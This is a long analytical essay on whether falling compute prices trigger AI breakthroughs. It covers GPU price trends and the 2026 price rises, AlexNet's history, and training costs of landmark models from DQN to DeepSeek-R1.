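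Epoch AI's 49% is the most recent estimate, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Across that interval, compute takes 4.5 to 7.5 years to become ten times cheaper. The estimate describes the average dollar spent on AI chips, and very large companies spend most of those dollars. For example, Google's TPU v6e appears to offer nearly six times as much computing per dollar as Nvidia's H100, but that calculation uses the price Google pays its manufacturing partners, which no individual can get.

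Actual prices date a threshold better than any smooth trend. An H100 running at 30% of its peak could do all of the Transformer's published training in about 37 hours. At the price in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), those hours cost about $100. If the same training cost $7,000 in 2017, its price fell about 1.6-fold a year. That is much faster than the usual 1.3-fold, partly because the H100's speed is for 16-bit numbers and the P100's is for 32-bit ones. The faster rate puts the $1,000 threshold in 2021, three years earlier than a 1.3-fold trend does.

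### The price rises of 2026

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of charts updated on 5 November, still puts price-performance growth at 49% a year. But its data end in December 2025, and many GPUs have since become much more expensive. A new RTX 5090 cost at least $5,000 in the United States in September 2026, up from $2,250 a year earlier and $1,999 when Nvidia announced it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*. A project that needed four of these cards had fallen below the $10,000 threshold, but its hardware cost then rose from $9,000 to at least $20,000. If price-performance improved 1.3-fold a year, reversing that increase would take about three years.

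The prices of other graphics cards then rose too. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) collected each card's lowest in-stock price in ten countries, and found in early November that prices had risen 35% in three months.

Scarce memory chips are a large part of the reason GPU prices have risen. *In a troubling sign, Nvidia RTX 50 series prices jump* (Khullar, 2026) links increases of up to 30% in South Korea to the price of graphics memory and to higher charges from TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips. Data-centre GPUs use a more expensive kind of memory, called high-bandwidth memory. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, it rose from 52% of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to 63% by May 2026.

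GPU rents also rose. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that a one-year contract for an H100 went from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and attributes part of the increase to memory prices. Contract prices for two common types of memory were heading for four and five times their level of a year earlier, and server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen. Some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned new installations, which left fewer GPUs to rent.

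Demand from AI companies also grew quickly in the same months, so memory was not the only cause. 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026), a Chinese-language news report, reports that H100 rents rose nearly 60% over the year to November and mentions tighter credit as another possible reason. The claim that the memory shortage raised GPU prices is well supported, but nobody has separated these effects, so any figure for how much it raised them would be a guess.

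潘 reports in *AI算力成本节节攀升，GPU价格"像石油一样"随供需起伏* that the cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand prices by about 30% in June, and that Amazon followed in July with a 20% increase on capacity that customers reserve in advance. Small customers did worst, because some cloud companies favoured their biggest customers when GPUs ran short. SemiAnalysis found that on-demand GPUs were sold out in early 2026 and that some large providers would no longer rent out a single machine. A researcher who needed just one machine on demand could not buy compute at the listed price.

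Even the current price is uncertain. In mid-October 2026, EconoTimes found that an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions, but a median of $3.53 in a sample of advertised rates. If hardware improves 1.3-fold a year, that gap equals almost a year of progress. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus, so rents may already be falling again. A sensible rule is to count a threshold as crossed only if the cost stays within the budget for a year, which is long enough to finish a project, and to record any later reversal.

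### What researchers have to work with

Surveys of researchers' hardware give some idea of how realistic the three test budgets are.

*Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023) reports a July 2021 survey of 312 researchers in language processing. Of the 229 who estimated how many GPUs they could use, 62% had fewer than eight, the number in the machine used to train the original Transformer. Fifteen respondents had about 86% of all the GPUs reported. In the previous year, 57% of participants had been unable to run experiments that mattered to one of their projects because they lacked computing resources.

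The survey found no statistically significant difference between industry and universities. Respondents at large companies reported more GPUs, but a few people with enormous resources accounted for most of the gap. An employer's name is therefore a poor guide to what a researcher could use, so a test should be based on the hardware behind each breakthrough. The survey is limited because participants volunteered, so people frustrated by a lack of GPUs may have been more likely to answer, and because it counted an old gaming card the same as a new data-centre chip.

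A 2024 survey of academic AI researchers had similar results. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that a typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time and that 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Four P100s could repeat the Transformer's published training in about 36 days, so an ordinary academic could do work on that scale. Four new H100s, at Epoch AI's 2025 price of $26,000 each, would cost $104,000, slightly more than a $100,000 budget.

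Cheaper rental doesn't help researchers who have no cloud budget, and cheaper cards help only when their laboratory next buys equipment. Even if affordable compute does lead to capability jumps, the jumps will therefore probably come some time after the date when the price crosses the threshold.

Some researchers also get computing free. Allen and Taufer describe American programmes that give out time on shared machines, one of which supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. Universities with the most research activity used roughly three-quarters of the computing time on such national resources between 2014 and 2023. A breakthrough on such a machine shows that a small group can succeed with access to computing, but not that falling prices provided that access.

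### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts has a simple way to measure sudden progress, which is to ask how many years of earlier progress arrived in a single step. Let *g* be the yearly gain on the earlier trend, *y* the new result, and *ŷ* the result that the trend predicted for that date. The size of the jump in years is

*D* = (*y* − *ŷ*) ÷ *g*.

*D* puts image recognition, chess and translation in the same unit, but it depends on what one measures and on which scale. Suppose a program's error rate falls from 10% to 9% to 8% in successive years, and then a new method cuts it to 2% the next year. In percentage points, the trend was a fall of one point a year, which predicted 7%, so the new method is five years ahead. In proportional terms, the error had been falling by about a tenth each year, so the new method is more than eleven years ahead. With a cut-off of ten years, the result counts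 as a jump only on the proportional scale.

Both scales are valid. Percentage points suit readers who care about the number of mistakes, while proportional changes make more sense near a ceiling, where each remaining error is usually harder to remove. The best safeguard is to use the measure the field used before the breakthrough, and to report both scales when they disagree.

The earlier trend may also be too short to trust. Only two ImageNet contests came before AlexNet, so a small change in either year's winning score would noticeably change the size of its jump.

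A measure designed to detect single jumps can miss a lasting acceleration. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, and the best score on it has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These language models work through a problem at length before answering. Models without that ability improved by 6 points a year. If 6 points was the earlier rate, each year now brings 2.3 years of the old progress, but the index would still need seven and a half years at the new pace to get ten years ahead of the old trend. A study that counts only jumps of at least ten years would therefore find none, so changes of pace need to be counted separately.

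Whether progress looks like a jump can also depend on how cost is treated. *The Price of Progress* argues that much of the recent improvement on difficult benchmarks was possible only because people used more expensive models. The best score at any price may rise suddenly when a company starts spending ten times as much on each answer, while the best score for a dollar may rise steadily over the same months. The score for a dollar is usually more relevant to individual researchers, but the score at any price makes headlines and tends to determine which results people remember as breakthroughs.

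### How a flexible budget can explain anything

The biggest risk in this procedure is choosing the budget after seeing the result. If compute per dollar grows 1.3-fold a year, a computation that costs $10,000 takes nearly nine years to fall to $1,000. Both sums are reasonable guesses at what an individual can spend, so the choice between them can move the threshold date by that much.

Take the Transformer again, and assume that its published runs cost $7,000 when the paper appeared in June 2017.

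| Budget | Date of threshold | When the paper came | What the timing seems to favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 2007 | 10 years after | Other causes |
| $10,000 | Early 2016 | 1 year after | Cheap access |
| $1,000 | Late 2024 | 7 years before | Largest budget |

One breakthrough can fit three explanations, depending on the budget we assume for an individual researcher. Each explanation's other predictions help a little in choosing between them. A cost of $7,000 was far below the most that anyone could spend on AI in 2017, which counts against the largest-budget explanation however early the paper came. But the choice between cheap access and other causes still depends on whether an individual had $10,000 or $100,000 to spend.

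A loose budget also makes it easier to mistake a coincidence for evidence. Suppose a jump has nothing to do with prices and is equally likely to happen at any time in a twenty-year period. Suppose also that the test allows a lag of up to five years, about how long Moravec thought unfamiliar computers took to become useful. With one fixed budget, the jump has a 25% chance of landing in the five years after the threshold. If the budget can be anything from $1,000 to $10,000, the threshold can fall anywhere in an 8.8-year stretch, and the chance rises to 69%. If the budget can go up to $100,000, the jump is certain to land within five years after some possible threshold.

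If seven out of ten jumps followed their thresholds, that would be impressive with a fixed budget, because chance alone would produce seven or more only about once in 300 tries. But if the budget can slide between $1,000 and $10,000, chance alone would produce seven on average.

Fixing the budget in advance is therefore the most important safeguard. Testing several budgets is fine if each is applied to every case and all the results appear side by side. The other choices also need to be fixed in advance, especially whether to count failed runs and whether to use rental or purchase prices, because each can move a threshold by years. Even then, Epoch AI allows for a threefold error in its confident estimates of training compute, which at 1.3-fold annual gains makes a threshold uncertain by about four years each way. A single case like that can barely distinguish a five-year lag from no lag,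 so the test needs many cases.

Those cases have to come from a complete list. People remember AlexNet because it succeeded, and a collection of famous successes will leave out the abilities that became affordable but then made no progress for fifteen years. *Compute Requirements* avoids part of this problem by selecting innovations based on whether the developers of two well-documented language models had used them. But every innovation on such a list worked. A full test also needs tasks that researchers were trying and failing to do, with estimates of how much compute eventually proved sufficient and when that much first became affordable.

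The last safeguard is to compare the years after a threshold with control periods. If jumps are no more frequent in the five years after a threshold than at other times in the same field, the threshold does not explain them, however many followed it. Periods when prices stop falling are especially useful because most other drivers of AI progress continue. Price-performance for AI chips rose only about 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, and consumer cards became far more expensive in 2026. If affordable compute leads to jumps, people with individual budgets should produce fewer of them in the years after such a period. The largest AI companies should be less affected by the 2026 increase, since SemiAnalysis reports that they often fix their rents for four or five years.

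## Deep learning's breakthrough in 2012 and the price of graphics chips

Within a few years of 2007, the arithmetic for training a neural network became about fifty times cheaper. At the usual rate, with computation per dollar doubling every two years, that drop would have taken more than a decade. AI Impacts had hoped to find a natural experiment like this.

The change came from GPUs, which had been on sale for years but were very hard to use for anything except graphics. Until 2007, a programmer had to translate a problem into drawing operations before a GPU could work on it (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010, *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*). A few researchers did this for small networks, with modest gains in speed. Then Nvidia released CUDA, a programming language similar to C, and anyone with a gaming computer could run ordinary calculations on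 its graphics card.

### Three laboratories with gaming cards

Raina, Madhavan and Ng at Stanford trained deep belief networks, which learn patterns from unlabelled data one layer at a time, on a single GTX 280 gaming card (*Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, 2009). The card was up to about 70 times as fast as a dual-core processor. It cut the time to train a network with 100 million weights from several weeks to about a day. Earlier deep belief networks in the published work they surveyed had fewer than four million weights.

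Cireşan's group in Lugano, Switzerland, used the same model of card to test whether plain networks with many layers simply needed more training time. Most researchers believed that such networks did not train well, and had turned to more complicated methods. The group used the old algorithm to train a large network on handwritten digits, which they kept slightly deforming to produce new examples. The network misread 0.35% of the test digits, compared with 0.39% for the best earlier method. The GPU did the main calculations 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor, so training took 114.5 hours instead of about six months.

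At the University of Toronto, George Dahl and Abdel-rahman Mohamed, two students of the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, began using GPUs for speech recognition in 2009. Their networks identified the basic sounds of speech more accurately than earlier methods. Krizhevsky, also Hinton's student, trained AlexNet using GPU code he had written for convolutional networks, which test every position in an image for the same small patterns.

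The Lugano group also used convolutional networks. In February 2012, months before AlexNet, Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber's *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* reported a system that made half as many errors as people did at recognising traffic signs. Its 25 networks took 37 hours to train on four GPUs. The group estimated that training on a set of about a million handwritten Chinese characters would have taken more than a year without its GPU code.

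Several small groups made progress at about the same time, on hardware that any of them could buy, as the cheap-access explanation predicts. These papers are also better evidence than later recollections, because the researchers named slow computers as the obstacle before anyone knew the result of the 2012 ImageNet contest. However, all three groups worked in established laboratories rather than as outsiders, and the Lugano group had a Swiss government grant.

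### How long after the price threshold did AlexNet come?

OpenAI estimates AlexNet's training compute from its two GTX 580 cards, each with a peak speed of 1.58 trillion FLOP/s, running for five and a half days at 33% of that peak. The result is about 5 × 10^17 FLOP. To finish the run in two months, a card would need an effective speed of

5 × 10^17 ÷ (60 × 86,400) ≈ 9.6 × 10^10 FLOP/s.

The Stanford experiment measured how quickly an earlier card, the GTX 280, could train a network. The card processed a million examples in 29 minutes on the experiment's largest network of the simplest type, which had 45 million weights. The training method takes about ten FLOP per weight for each example, which implies a speed of 2.6 × 10^11 FLOP/s. At that speed, AlexNet's arithmetic would take about 22 days. The GTX 280 went on sale in June 2008 for $649, which is under $1,000 in 2025 dollars.

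An older card, the $599 GeForce 8800 GTX, could have done the arithmetic in about 50 days if it had also reached 33% of its peak speed. Nvidia launched it in November 2006, and CUDA made it practical for this work in 2007. A single run therefore crossed the price threshold in 2007 by this estimate, or in 2008 by measured speed, four or five years before AlexNet.

The lag is less than two years if it is counted from when gaming cards had enough memory to hold AlexNet. The network filled two cards with three gigabytes each, and gaming cards with that much memory appeared only around the start of 2011. The earlier GTX 280 had one gigabyte. But a smaller network would still have done well. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained a version on one GTX 580 with half as many pattern detectors in each convolutional layer, and its error rate was only 1.2 percentage points higher.

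The sixty or seventy runs in Krizhevsky's year of experiments matter more. At 22 days each, 65 runs would have taken a single GTX 280 nearly four years. The table shows when each test budget would first have been enough to finish all 65 runs within a year, ignoring memory limits.

| Budget | When the whole project became affordable | Lag before AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Shortly after 2012 | None |
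| $10,000 | 2008, with four GTX 280s | 4 years |
| $100,000 | 2007, with about nine 8800 GTXs | 5 years |

Krizhevsky's own machine probably cost about $1,500, slightly more than the smallest budget. Before GPUs became programmable, even $100,000 would not have been enough. Based on the Stanford timings, the project would have needed roughly 270 dual-core computers for a year. Cireşan and colleagues also point out that slow communication makes it hard to split this kind of training across a cluster.

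AlexNet fits the cheap-access explanation about as well as a single case can. It arrived within five years of the affordability threshold on any of the three budgets. The choice of budget moves that threshold by about six years, because so much of the fall in price came at once. For the Transformer, the choice moved the threshold by about 17 years and changed which explanation the timing favoured.

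### Was it a jump?

The ImageNet contest counted an answer as wrong if the correct label was not among a program's five best guesses. The best program was wrong 28.2% of the time in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. AlexNet cut this to 16.4% in 2012, or 15.3% in a version that also learned from additional images. The 16.4% version combined five networks. A single network, which is what OpenAI's compute estimate covers, was wrong 18.2% of the time.

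AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* finds that AlexNet was less than ten years ahead of the earlier trend, although the error rate fell by more than nine points in a year, after falling by 2.4 the year before, which looks like a jump. AlexNet was three years ahead when measured by the raw error rate, four by its logarithm, and six by its reciprocal (one divided by the error rate). The logarithm and reciprocal give more credit for improvements when few errors remain.

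That finding rests on two earlier contests. A straight line can pass through any two points, so two contests cannot show how much the winning score normally varies from year to year. AI Impacts itself calls the shape of the trend "entirely ambiguous." If the 2011 winner had been wrong 26.6% of the time instead of 25.8%, AlexNet would have been ten years ahead on the reciprocal scale.

The 2012 runner-up had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner, which suggests that the older methods had almost stopped improving. Fitting a line through the two earlier winners and this runner-up gives much larger jumps.

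| Scale | Years ahead, using 2010 and 2011 | Years ahead, adding the 2012 runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 3 | 9 |
| Logarithm of error rate | 4 | 12 |
| Reciprocal of error rate | 6 | 16 |

Three points are still very few, and the second column should not replace the first as the correct answer. But the finding that AlexNet was not a ten-year jump is too fragile to count against the cheap-access explanation.

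Results on other tests also improved sharply. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, Cireşan and colleagues reduced the error rate from 18.5% to 11.2%, and on traffic signs their program made a third as many errors as the next-best one. The gain on handwritten digits was much smaller, partly because few errors were left to remove.

### Google's 16,000 processor cores

Google ran a far more expensive experiment in the same period. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, trained a network with a billion connections for three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores in total. The network learned from unlabeled single frames taken from 10 million YouTube videos. One of its units came to respond to human faces, distinguishing them from other images with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for always answering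 "no face." Another responded to cats. After further training with labels, the network correctly identified 15.8% of images across 22,000 categories, a 70% improvement on the best earlier result.

Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, reproduced Google's face and cat detectors in a couple of days on three machines, each with four GTX 680 gaming cards. Their best face detector scored 88.2%, on a slightly different set of images. The Register (2013), citing Wired, put the cost of Google's hardware at about $1 million and that of the GPU system at about $20,000. The lower figure must refer to the three-machine system, because Coates and colleagues also used a 16-machine cluster whose 64 cards alone would have cost about $32,000 at their launch price of $499 each.

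Google had the result first, and a university group matched it about a year and a half later for a fiftieth of the price, which is the order the largest-budget explanation predicts. But the amounts of computation differed much less than the prices. At the speeds Coates and colleagues measured, twelve GTX 680s could do about 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP in two days, roughly three times the compute of one AlexNet run. Google's hardware cost so much largely because Google used ordinary processors for work that suited GPUs.

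The cheaper machine also produced the more influential result. In March 2013 Google bought the small company that Hinton had formed with his AlexNet co-authors, Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. This is evidence that the biggest spender doesn't always lead, at least when a much cheaper kind of hardware has just become available.

The reproduction is weaker evidence of what an outsider could have done. Andrew Ng co-wrote the Stanford GPU paper, the Google paper and the reproduction, and Coates and colleagues thank Le for helping them repeat the results. They already had the method, which is usually the expensive part to discover. Their first GPU code also ran at less than a third of the card's peak speed, and they had to change the network's structure slightly to make it faster.

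When they used the full cluster to train a network with 11 billion weights, about six times as many, its best face detector was 86.5% accurate, down from 88.2%, and its best cat detector was 69.4% accurate, down from 73.0%. Researchers could now afford to train larger networks than they knew how to use.

### Hinton's four causes

In talks after 2012, Hinton gave four reasons why neural networks had disappointed people in the 1980s and 1990s, only one of which concerned computing power. Labelled datasets were thousands of times too small, and computers were millions of times too slow. Researchers started training from badly chosen weights and used the wrong activation function, the rule that turns a unit's total input into its output.

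A speedup in the millions between 1991 and 2011 is realistic. Cireşan and colleagues calculated that a fast desktop processor in 2011 was more than 60,000 times as fast as one from 20 years earlier, and that a GPU added another factor of 50 to 100, for a combined factor of 3 to 6 million.

With poor starting weights, the correction signal can shrink as it passes backwards through the layers, so the earliest layers hardly learn. In 2006 Hinton's group got around this by first training each layer on unlabelled data. But the Lugano networks set records starting from small random weights, and AlexNet started from random weights too, so neither needed this layer-by-layer training. The technique may have helped by persuading researchers to take deep networks seriously again, and Cireşan and colleagues allow that it might still help with small datasets.

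The case for the activation function is stronger. Older networks used an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends, which weakens the correction signal. AlexNet used the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes positive inputs through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In a test on CIFAR-10, Krizhevsky and colleagues found that a small network with ReLUs learned six times as fast as one with the older function. If the same held for the full network, Krizhevsky's year of experiments would have taken six years with the older function. A sixfold speedup is equivalent to about five years of hardware progress at the usual rate. The Lugano results show that the older function could work, but ReLU may have been what made the project feasible for a student with two graphics cards.

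AlexNet also relied on an important new method, dropout, which Hinton's group introduced in 2012. Dropout randomly switches off some units during training, which makes it harder for a network to memorise its examples. Without it, AlexNet overfitted badly, doing much better on the training photographs than on new ones.

Labelled data is the most serious alternative to the price of computing as an explanation for the 2012 breakthrough. AI Impacts dates the release of the ImageNet database to 2009 and the first contest, which supplied about 1.2 million labelled photographs for training, to 2010. A capable graphics card had been on sale since 2008, so a researcher with a budget of $10,000 could afford the computing before the data was available. One can reasonably argue that the data made AlexNet possible two years after the first contest, and that the crossing of the price threshold four years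 before AlexNet was a coincidence.

The older tests help to separate the effect of cheap computing from that of new data. The handwritten-digit collection dated from 1998, and the standard speech collection was older still. Progress on both came soon after GPUs became programmable, with no new data. For the digits, Cireşan and colleagues also deliberately used an old algorithm, so cheap computing produced the record almost by itself, though the improvement was small. The much larger gain on photographs came where researchers had both GPUs and a large new dataset.

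Google's experiment also suggests that better hardware did not remove the need for labels. It had far more money and more images than AlexNet, but almost all its training used unlabelled pictures, and its most famous result was a detector that recognised faces less accurately than people do.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software, whether or not they are better than their rivals. Neural networks are her main example of an idea that lost for decades. Researchers had invented backpropagation, the algorithm that corrects a network's weights, by the 1960s or 1970s and combined it with convolutional networks by 1989. Yet the approach gained wide acceptance only about three decades later.

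Her explanation is that ordinary processors were badly suited to the job. They do few operations at once and have to move all the data through a narrow channel between processor and memory. Engineers built special machines for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, but without a consumer market they could not afford to keep improving them. Video-game players later paid for the development of parallel chips that happened to suit neural networks.

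Training networks with many layers on ordinary processors was possible, but slow or expensive. Google trained one on 16,000 cores, and the Lugano digit network would have needed about six months on a single processor. Hooker therefore overstates the problem in writing that ordinary processors made such training impossible. A price threshold based on effective speed already accounts for this difficulty, since badly suited hardware delivers few useful operations per dollar.

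Even so, her argument implies that forecasters should watch specific types of chip, not just the average price of computing. That average had been falling steadily for decades and would not have predicted a breakthrough in 2012. If their performance per dollar had doubled every two years, ordinary processors would not have matched the GPUs of 2008 until about 2020. The date of the breakthrough depended on one type of chip, developed for games, becoming easy to program.

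The claim that hardware determines which ideas succeed, regardless of merit, is much harder to test. Hooker's evidence includes capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to recognise objects from different angles, which ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs. Nobody knows whether they would have succeeded on better-suited chips, and Hooker acknowledges that such counterfactuals are difficult to establish. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) adds that researchers can also influence hardware by writing software for new kinds of chip before they are widely available, which creates demand for them. Researchers have influenced hardware in this way since 2012, but Nvidia did not design the GTX 280 or GTX 580 around neural networks.

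### Gwern's argument about failed experiments

In *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, the pseudonymous writer gwern makes the fullest case that cheap computing triggered the breakthrough. Gwern argues that researchers with the right techniques could have produced impressive neural networks years earlier on existing supercomputers. But finding those techniques required many failed experiments, and nobody would pay for supercomputer time on an approach with such a poor record. Progress therefore had to wait until failed experiments cost almost nothing to run.

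Gwern argues that neural networks were also at a special disadvantage while computers were slow. On small problems, a researcher can beat a general learning method by building in expert knowledge. The general method improves more as computing power grows, but nobody can see this before the larger computers exist. Until then, it keeps losing to the hand-built methods, attracts little money and looks worse than it is.

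The early GPU work fits gwern's account of trial and error well. Raina and colleagues used their card for deep belief networks, and Google's researchers also relied on unlabelled data, but neither approach won the ImageNet contest. In 2009 even specialists did not know which kind of network was worth the extra computing power, and inexpensive cards let them try several. The sixty or seventy training runs behind AlexNet are a more direct example of this trial and error.

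Better ideas could arguably have replaced the missing hardware. By 2019, researchers could train a network to AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less compute. With those methods, a dual-core computer from 2008 could in principle have done this in about five weeks without a GPU.

A commenter in the discussion of *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* answers that people misread such comparisons, because researchers would not have run the experiments behind most of the later improvements if the price of computing had stayed constant. This is plausible, and it is the same reason for excluding algorithmic progress from a price threshold. But it also makes the theory hard to refute, because any useful idea that appeared after computers got faster can count as a product of faster computers.

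Gwern's account fits ImageNet less well. Gwern argues that cheap experiments had to reveal the right techniques before anyone could justify creating the necessary datasets, but Fei-Fei Li's group completed ImageNet three years before AlexNet provided that justification. In a passage that gwern quotes in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Sutskever agrees that the ideas already existed but says that both labelled data and computing power were missing. He says researchers also needed the conviction that combining them would work.

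Google poses the strongest challenge to the claim that only near-free hardware could break the trap. In 2011 its cluster had enough computing power to repeat Krizhevsky's entire year of experiments in about two weeks, ignoring communication time between machines. Its researchers already believed in very large networks and had persuaded the company to pay for one. They trained it on unlabelled video frames, while Krizhevsky, a student with two gaming cards, trained his on labelled photographs.

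## What landmark AI systems since 2012 cost, and who could have paid

AlexNet fits the cheap-access explanation well, but it is famous partly because a student trained it in a bedroom. A fairer test needs a list of models compiled for other reasons. Epoch AI's table of notable models covers 1950 to September 2025 and gives training compute wherever there is enough information to estimate it. According to Epoch AI's *AI Models*, a model is notable if it improved on the best result on a recognised benchmark, drew over 1,000 citations, had over a million monthly users, was highly significant historically or cost over $1 million to develop.

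The count below estimates how many of those training runs an individual could have paid for. From 2013 to 2015, the best gaming cards cost about $1,000. At the speed and 33% utilisation that OpenAI uses in its estimates, one card could do about 10^19 FLOP in two months. For later years, the count uses rental prices of $2 an hour for an A100 GPU in 2022 and $1.70 an hour for an H100 in 2025, with both running at 30% of their peak speed. Budgets are in 2025 dollars.

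| Period | Notable models with a compute estimate | Run cost under $10,000 | Run cost under $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2015 | 35 | 32 (91%) | 35 (100%) |
| 2022 | 59 | 19 (32%) | 31 (53%) |
| January–September 2025 | 22 | 0 | 2 (9%) |

A small laboratory could have afforded almost every notable training run before 2016, but almost none by 2025. The trend does not depend much on the assumed prices. If an A100 cost $4 an hour in 2022, the number of runs that cost under $10,000 falls from 19 to 16.

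The 19 affordable models of 2022 were mostly specialized. They include DiffDock, which predicts how drug molecules attach to proteins, the weather model FourCastNet, and AlphaTensor, which found faster ways to multiply matrices. The models that could write, answer questions or draw whatever a user asked for, such as GPT-3.5 and DALL·E 2, cost far more than $100,000.

Missing data probably affects the 2025 row most. Epoch AI has a compute figure for only 38% of the models in its full database, and its notable list has none for GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, so the data omit expensive runs. But the list also admits any model costing over $1 million, which makes recent years look more expensive than they would if it selected models on achievement alone.

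### Fourteen landmark systems

A shorter list of well-known systems shows who built each one and what it could do. These systems were chosen for their fame, so they serve as examples and are weaker evidence than the count above.

| System | What it showed | Builder | Training FLOP | Cost of final run | Smallest test budget that covers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, December 2013 | Learning Atari games from the screen | DeepMind | 2.8 × 10^15 | $500 | $1,000 |
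| GANs, June 2014 | Generating images by training two networks against each other | University of Montreal | At most 5.2 × 10^17 | $500 | $1,000 |
| ResNet-152, December 2015 | Training a network 152 layers deep | Microsoft | 1.0 × 10^19 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| AlphaGo Lee, early 2016 | Beating one of the world's best Go players | DeepMind | 1.9 × 10^21 | $185,000 | None |
| GPT-1, June 2018 | Adapting one language model to many tasks | OpenAI | 1.8 × 10^19 | $3,200 | $10,000 |
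| BERT-Large, October 2018 | Record scores on many tests of language understanding | Google | 2.8 × 10^20 | $6,900 | $10,000 |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Doing new tasks from a few written examples | OpenAI | 3.1 × 10^23 | $4.6 million | None |
| AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | Predicting protein structures at close to laboratory accuracy | DeepMind | 3.0 × 10^21 | $45,000 | $100,000 |
| Stable Diffusion, April 2022 | Drawing from text with a model anyone could download | Runway and two German universities | 5.0 × 10^22 | $300,000–600,000 | None |
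| GPT-4, March 2023 | Passing many professional exams | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10^25 | $40 million | None |
| o1, September 2024 | Reasoning at length before answering | OpenAI | Not published | Not published | None |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Similar reasoning in a downloadable model | DeepSeek | 4.0 × 10^24 | $6.3 million | None |
| Tiny Recursive Model, October 2025 | Solving grid puzzles with 7 million weights | Samsung | At most 3 × 10^20 | $500 | $1,000 |
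| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | Record score on Epoch AI's combined index | Anthropic | Not published | Not published | None |

The costs up to early 2016 are for buying enough gaming cards to finish the training run in two months. A $499 card could have done DQN's arithmetic in about an hour. ResNet needed one $999 card for the full two months, and that price is just above the smallest budget after adjusting for inflation. GPT-1's cost is based on the $2 an hour assumed earlier for the Transformer, and BERT's on the public rental price of the Google chips that trained it. AlphaFold 2's cost assumes the same number of operations per dollar as GPT-3's.

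The GPT-4 figure comes from *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024). It covers the hardware's loss of value during the final training run, plus electricity. Pricing the paper's training runs at public cloud rates instead gives figures about twice as high on average.

Stable Diffusion represents latent diffusion here, a method that generates an image in compressed form and then expands it, because Epoch AI has no compute estimate for the method's first version, from December 2021. OpenAI has not published o1's compute, but o1 almost certainly began with a model about as large as GPT-4o, which Epoch AI estimates took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Anthropic has not published a figure for Claude Fable 5.2, but Kaplan writes that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP. A run of 10^26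 FLOP would cost about $260 million at October 2026 H100 rental prices, and one a hundred times smaller would still cost $2.6 million.

All three systems from before 2016 fit a $10,000 budget. Of the eleven later systems, Stable Diffusion and DeepSeek-R1 mainly made existing abilities available to download, and the Tiny Recursive Model mainly showed that a small network could do something larger ones already did. Among the other eight, the final training runs of GPT-1 and BERT fit the $10,000 budget, and AlphaFold 2's fits a $100,000 budget. Those of the eight that came after 2020 fit none of the budgets.

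Most of the inexpensive runs did not come from small groups. Seven of the fourteen runs fit one of the budgets. Companies or company-like laboratories made six of those, and a university alone made the other, GANs. DeepMind was still a start-up in 2013, which roughly fits the cheap-access explanation, but Microsoft, Google and Samsung had plenty of money for computers.

The largest-budget explanation also fits some of the same systems poorly. Of the landmark systems, only AlphaGo Lee, GPT-3 and GPT-4 used more compute than any earlier model in Epoch AI's list. BERT used about a thirtieth as much as the largest run of its time, and AlphaFold 2 about a hundredth as much as GPT-3. The other-causes explanation fits AlphaFold 2 better than either the affordability or the largest-budget explanation does. AlphaFold 2 was trained on a public archive of protein structures that laboratories had contributed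 to for almost fifty years, and DeepMind could have paid for a run of that size several years earlier.

### The final run and the research behind it

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with abilities similar to o1's. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* reports that investors sold technology shares because they feared that cheap models would threaten the leaders. DeepSeek published the US$294,000 figure in *Nature* that September, and it would make R1 look almost affordable for a university department.

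The $294,000 covers only the last stage of the work, in which DeepSeek taught V3, a general language model it had already trained, to reason. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts the cost of the base model at about $6 million, so the reasoning stage made up less than 5% of the combined cost.

Experiments and failed runs add to that cost. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports that DeepSeek also used A100 chips for preparatory work on a smaller prototype, and that outside estimates for the V3 project range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a large model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final run. If that range held for DeepSeek, R1's computing would have cost between $7.5 million and $25 million, excluding wages.

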